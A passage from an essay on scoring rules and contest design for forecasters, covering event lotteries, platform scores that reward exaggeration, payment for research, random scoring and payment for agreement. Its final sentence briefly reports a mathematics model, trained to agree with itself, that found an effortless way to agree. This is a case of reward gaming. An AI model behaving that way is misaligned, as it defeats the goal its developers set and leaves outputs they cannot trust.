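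With n forecasters, the lottery gives none of them more than a 2/n chance of winning. With 100 entrants, even someone who foresaw every result would have at most a 2% chance, and averaging the chances over many events doesn't raise that limit. For contests with many events, the paper therefore proposes a second version, I-ELF, which holds a separate lottery for each event to award one point and gives the prize to whoever has the most points. Honesty is still optimal if forecasters learn nothing about the other events from news about one, because a better chance of winning any point improves their chance of winning the prize. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

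Election forecasts often break that condition. Suppose a contest covers hundreds of races and a single national swing decides them all. Whoever scores best on one race then scores best on nearly all of them and almost certainly collects the most points. The contest then works like the original one, and forecasters can gain by gambling on the swing.

### How many events a fair contest needs

Even with independent events, I-ELF may need a great many events to pick out the best forecaster. Frongillo and colleagues show why with an example of one perfect forecaster and 99 terrible ones. The perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each point and each of the others has just under 1%, so one of the 99 is likely to be ahead by luck until there have been many events.

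The table gives the number of events that guarantees a good winner at least 95% of the time in a contest with 100 forecasters, calculated from the paper's formulas. A winner counts as good if their mean squared distance from the true chances exceeds the best forecaster's by no more than 0.1. This standard is lenient, because someone who is typically 32 percentage points off can beat someone who is always exactly right and still count as a good winner.

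| Method | Events that are enough |
|---|---|
| Best total score, if everybody were honest | 1,520 |
| I-ELF, by the original proof | 17.6 million |
| I-ELF, by Frongillo and colleagues' proof | 444,000 |

The Kaggle basketball contest had 442 forecasters and 2,278 events. The numbers of events given for I-ELF are certainly enough, and fewer might be. But Frongillo and colleagues also prove that the number of events I-ELF needs grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters, which is a drawback in large contests.

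They avoid this by no longer requiring exact honesty. Their alternative uses Follow the Regularized Leader, a family of methods from machine learning. It also chooses the winner at random and strongly favours high total scores, but the odds change smoothly, so a small change in one report can't decide the contest. A forecaster whose report is further than a set distance from his belief has a lower chance of winning than he would with some other report, whatever his rivals do. The number of events needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, as it would if everyone were honest. This is probably the better choice for most organisers, since a forecast that is a point or two off does little harm and few contests have enough questions for I-ELF's guarantee to apply.

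A lottery does not remove the reward for finishing first on a published ranking. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster may value reputation more than money, and can enter many contests and publicise only the wins. They suggest keeping the winners anonymous, but that would also remove much of the reason for entering.

### A platform score that rewarded exaggeration

Forecasting websites have also used scores that reward dishonest reports from people who only want a good average. Sempere and Lawsen found that Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and other sites on the same software multiplied a forecaster's average daily Brier loss by the share of the time the question was open that the forecaster had a forecast in place. A question closed when it resolved, so if one that was due to run for 100 days resolved after ten, the forecasts from those ten days counted in full.

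Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's planned life and can't happen after that. If it happens, the early forecast makes up the whole score. If it doesn't, the early forecast makes up only half, because the forecaster then says 0% for the rest of the period. An early report of *x* therefore has an expected loss of

0.6(1 − x)² + 0.4 × ½x²

The expected loss is lowest when the forecaster reports 75%. Reporting 75% instead of an honest 60% reduces the expected loss from 0.168 to 0.150, or by about 11%. Under a proper score, the same lie would raise it from 0.240 to 0.263.

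The distortion is greater when the event can happen only in a short period at the start. If there is a 10% chance that it happens in the first two weeks of a year-long question, and none after that, the best early report is 74%. If there is a 1% chance that it happens on the first day of a two-year question, the best report is 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but their own formula gives the lower figure.)

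They suggest dividing by the planned length of the question instead of its actual length. The first two weeks then carry the same weight no matter when the question resolves, and the best early report in the year-long example is 10%. Metaculus, another forecasting site, already did this in 2021. Its new users were often surprised to earn few points on questions that resolved early.

It isn't clear how many people exploited the flaw. Sempere and Lawsen show that forecasts on one question, about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, started out very high, as the score would encourage. But they doubt that anyone did this deliberately, and forecasters may have overestimated the chance. Good Judgment Inc told them that it already knew about the problem and had raised it during the government tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, where the other participants voted against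 correcting it. It also said that its professional forecasters used a platform with a proper score.

A proper score for each question can also fail when a site combines scores across many questions. If a site ranks people by their average Brier loss, a forecaster with an average of 0.16 should skip every question whose chance is between 20% and 80%, even if he knows the chance exactly. The principal then gets no forecasts from him on the questions where she is least certain.

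Some sites instead add up how far each forecaster beats the average score of the others, which rewards people who know nothing. If two forecasters say 20% and 80%, their average loss is 0.34 whatever happens. A third who copies their midpoint, 50%, has a loss of 0.25 and so beats the average by 0.09. In 2021, one of the two authors, who was in the top 50 on Metaculus, thought that someone who copied the community's forecast on every question could reach the top 100 in a few months. Copied forecasts also slow the community forecast's response to news, because copiers rarely update them.

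One remedy is to treat each forecaster as having made the community forecast until they enter their own. Nobody then gains by copying that forecast or skipping hard questions. Comparative scores also discourage forecasters from sharing what they know, since sharing helps their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying a group for its combined accuracy, although each member may then leave the work to the others.

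### Paying for the work of finding out

Even a proper score, which gives a forecaster no reason to lie, may give him little reason to do research. In an event lottery with 100 entrants and a $10,000 prize, research that moves his belief from 50% to either 10% or 90% lowers his expected Brier loss by 0.16. This raises his chance of winning by 0.16 percentage points, which is worth $16. If the research takes a day, he would do better to skip it and report 50%.

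The choice of proper score also matters. An honest forecaster's expected score is the height of the curve G at his belief, so research raises it by the average height of G at his belief after the research minus the height at his belief before. In the table, the principal has scaled the Brier and logarithmic scores so that the research just described raises the forecaster's expected payment by $100 under either score.

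| What the research does | Value under the Brier score | Value under the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Moves 50% to 10% or 90% | $100 | $100 |
| Moves 5% to 1% or 9% | $1 | $5.23 |

If researching the rare event costs $3, only a forecaster paid by the logarithmic score will do it. Under either score, he expects to earn the most by reporting what he believes, whether or not he has done the research.

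The same difference appears when he can do research in small steps. Suppose he estimates a candidate's chance by looking up similar candidates in past races, and each lookup costs him $1 of time. If the principal deducts $10,000 times his Brier loss, he stops after about 50 lookups when roughly half of such candidates won, but after about 22 when only 5% did. If she pays $5,000 times the logarithmic score, he stops after about 50 in both cases.

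*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) compares scoring rules by an "incentivization index" from Neyman's work with Noarov and Weinberg on how precise a forecast each rule encourages. The best rule depends on how the principal measures error, but some simple polynomial rules do almost as well. A principal who cares most about rare events should therefore choose a different rule than a principal who mainly faces close races.

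The principal may not know what research costs each forecaster. Braverman and Oshri (2014), in *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures*, solve this problem by combining a scoring rule with an auction. The principal hires the best forecaster and does as well as if she had the second-best on her own staff. This can happen in an ordinary second-price auction. Suppose one forecaster's research would be worth $10,000 to her and cost him $3,000, and another's would be worth $9,000 and cost him $4,000. She auctions a contract that pays the winner the full value of his forecast to her. They bid $7,000 and $5,000, and the first wins and pays her the second's bid. Her gain is that $5,000, the same as if she had employed the second forecaster and covered his costs.

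### Scoring only some of the questions

All these payments depend on outcomes, which can be slow or expensive to determine. Suppose a principal has 100 questions but can afford to find the answers to only ten. She can collect all the forecasts, draw ten questions at random, and pay only for those. If she scores a share *s* of the questions and divides each payment by *s*, the forecaster's expected pay from any report is the same as if she had scored them all.

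For example, suppose a scorer deducts $100 times the Brier loss on each question from a forecaster's payment. The forecaster believes that an event has a 60% chance, but his employer will give him $3 if he says 80%. The lie adds 0.04 to his expected Brier loss, which costs him $4, so he stays honest. If the scorer instead scores one question in ten at random and leaves the deduction unchanged, the lie costs him 40 cents on average and he tells it. If she raises the deduction to $1,000 times the loss, the lie costs him $4 on average again. Raising the deduction also preserves his reason to do research, since a better forecast earns him the same expected reward as it would if she scored every question.

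The person paying the forecaster must draw the questions after he has reported, or he will be honest only about the ones that count. She must also be able to make large payments. If she pays in chances of winning a prize, she may not be able to multiply those chances by ten, because no chance can exceed 100%. In that case, she has to offer a larger prize.

Random scoring is less effective with a forecaster who dislikes risk. Suppose his satisfaction grows with the square root of his pay, and the principal pays him $100 times one minus his Brier loss. If she instead pays ten times as much one time in ten, and nothing otherwise, a lie lowers his satisfaction by only 32% as much as before (10% × √10). If he values his employer's approval as much as before, he may now lie to win it. Spreading the payment over many questions helps, because his total pay then depends less on chance.

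The principal has to include in the draw every question she wants answered honestly. A question about 2100 can't be in it, so random scoring doesn't help with questions that never resolve. She also can't let the result decide whether a question counts. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell who was forecasting whether the American government would sue certain technology companies by 2025. A lawsuit could earn him points soon, but a "no" could come only years later, when he probably wouldn't care about his score. His best report was therefore close to 100%, whatever he believed. If the principal waits until the closing date to pay, whichever result occurs, the forecaster has to care about both results, although he then waits longer for his money.

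### Paying forecasters for agreeing

When outcomes are scarce, a principal can score forecasters against one another immediately, which can also reduce the role of luck. *WOMAC* (2025) gives the example of an expert who says 6% when the true chance is 5%, and the event happens. His Brier loss against the outcome is 0.88, while the loss for someone who said 50% is only 0.25. *WOMAC* instead scores him against an estimate built from other forecasts, such as the average forecast of those who have done best on past outcomes. If that average is 4%, his loss is 0.0004 and the other forecaster's is 0.21.

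But a forecaster scored against an average does best to report what he expects the average to be. If he has private evidence that the probability is 80% but expects the others to say 50%, he should say 50%, and the principal loses the evidence she most needs. Using outcomes to choose whose forecasts go into the average keeps it from drifting far from the truth over many questions, but this is only possible when outcomes are available.

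Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown have argued that combining payment for agreement with random checks can require more checks than using random checks alone. To see how, suppose two forecasters answer yes-or-no questions on which either answer is equally likely to be right. Each can spend $1 on research and be right 90% of the time, or skip it and be right half the time.

With checks alone, the principal pays $10 for a right answer on the questions she checks and a fixed fee on the rest. Research raises the chance of being right by 40 percentage points, which adds $4 to the expected payment on a question she checks. She therefore has to check a quarter of the questions for research to add an average of $1 per question.

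Now suppose that on unchecked questions she pays each forecaster $10 when their answers agree. If she still checks a quarter of the questions and both forecasters do the research, each makes an average of $7.40 per question after costs. But if both always say "yes", they agree every time and each makes $8.75. A forecaster who does the research while his colleague always says "yes" makes only $5. She would have to check more than two thirds of the questions for him to earn more by doing the research than by also saying "yes".

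She could design the payment better by subtracting the rate at which the two forecasters' answers match on different questions. Two people who always say "yes" match just as often on different questions as on the same one, so they earn nothing for agreeing. Two who do the research match 82% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time on different questions, so each earns $3.20 per unchecked question. Checking a quarter of the questions is then enough to break up a pact to always say "yes".

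But the forecasters can still coordinate without doing research. If they answer "yes" to every even-numbered question and "no" to every odd one, they agree on every question, while their answers to different questions match only about half the time. This earns them $5 per unchecked question, more than they earn for research, so the principal must again check two thirds of the questions. Forecasters could also coordinate by copying a published community forecast.

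Forecasters who work separately may not coordinate on anything so artificial, and the truth may be the easiest thing for them to agree on. If so, paying for agreement encourages research even on questions the principal never checks, as long as each forecaster expects the others to do the research too. She is relying on them not to find a way to agree that takes less effort, but the mathematics model that was trained to agree with itself did find one.
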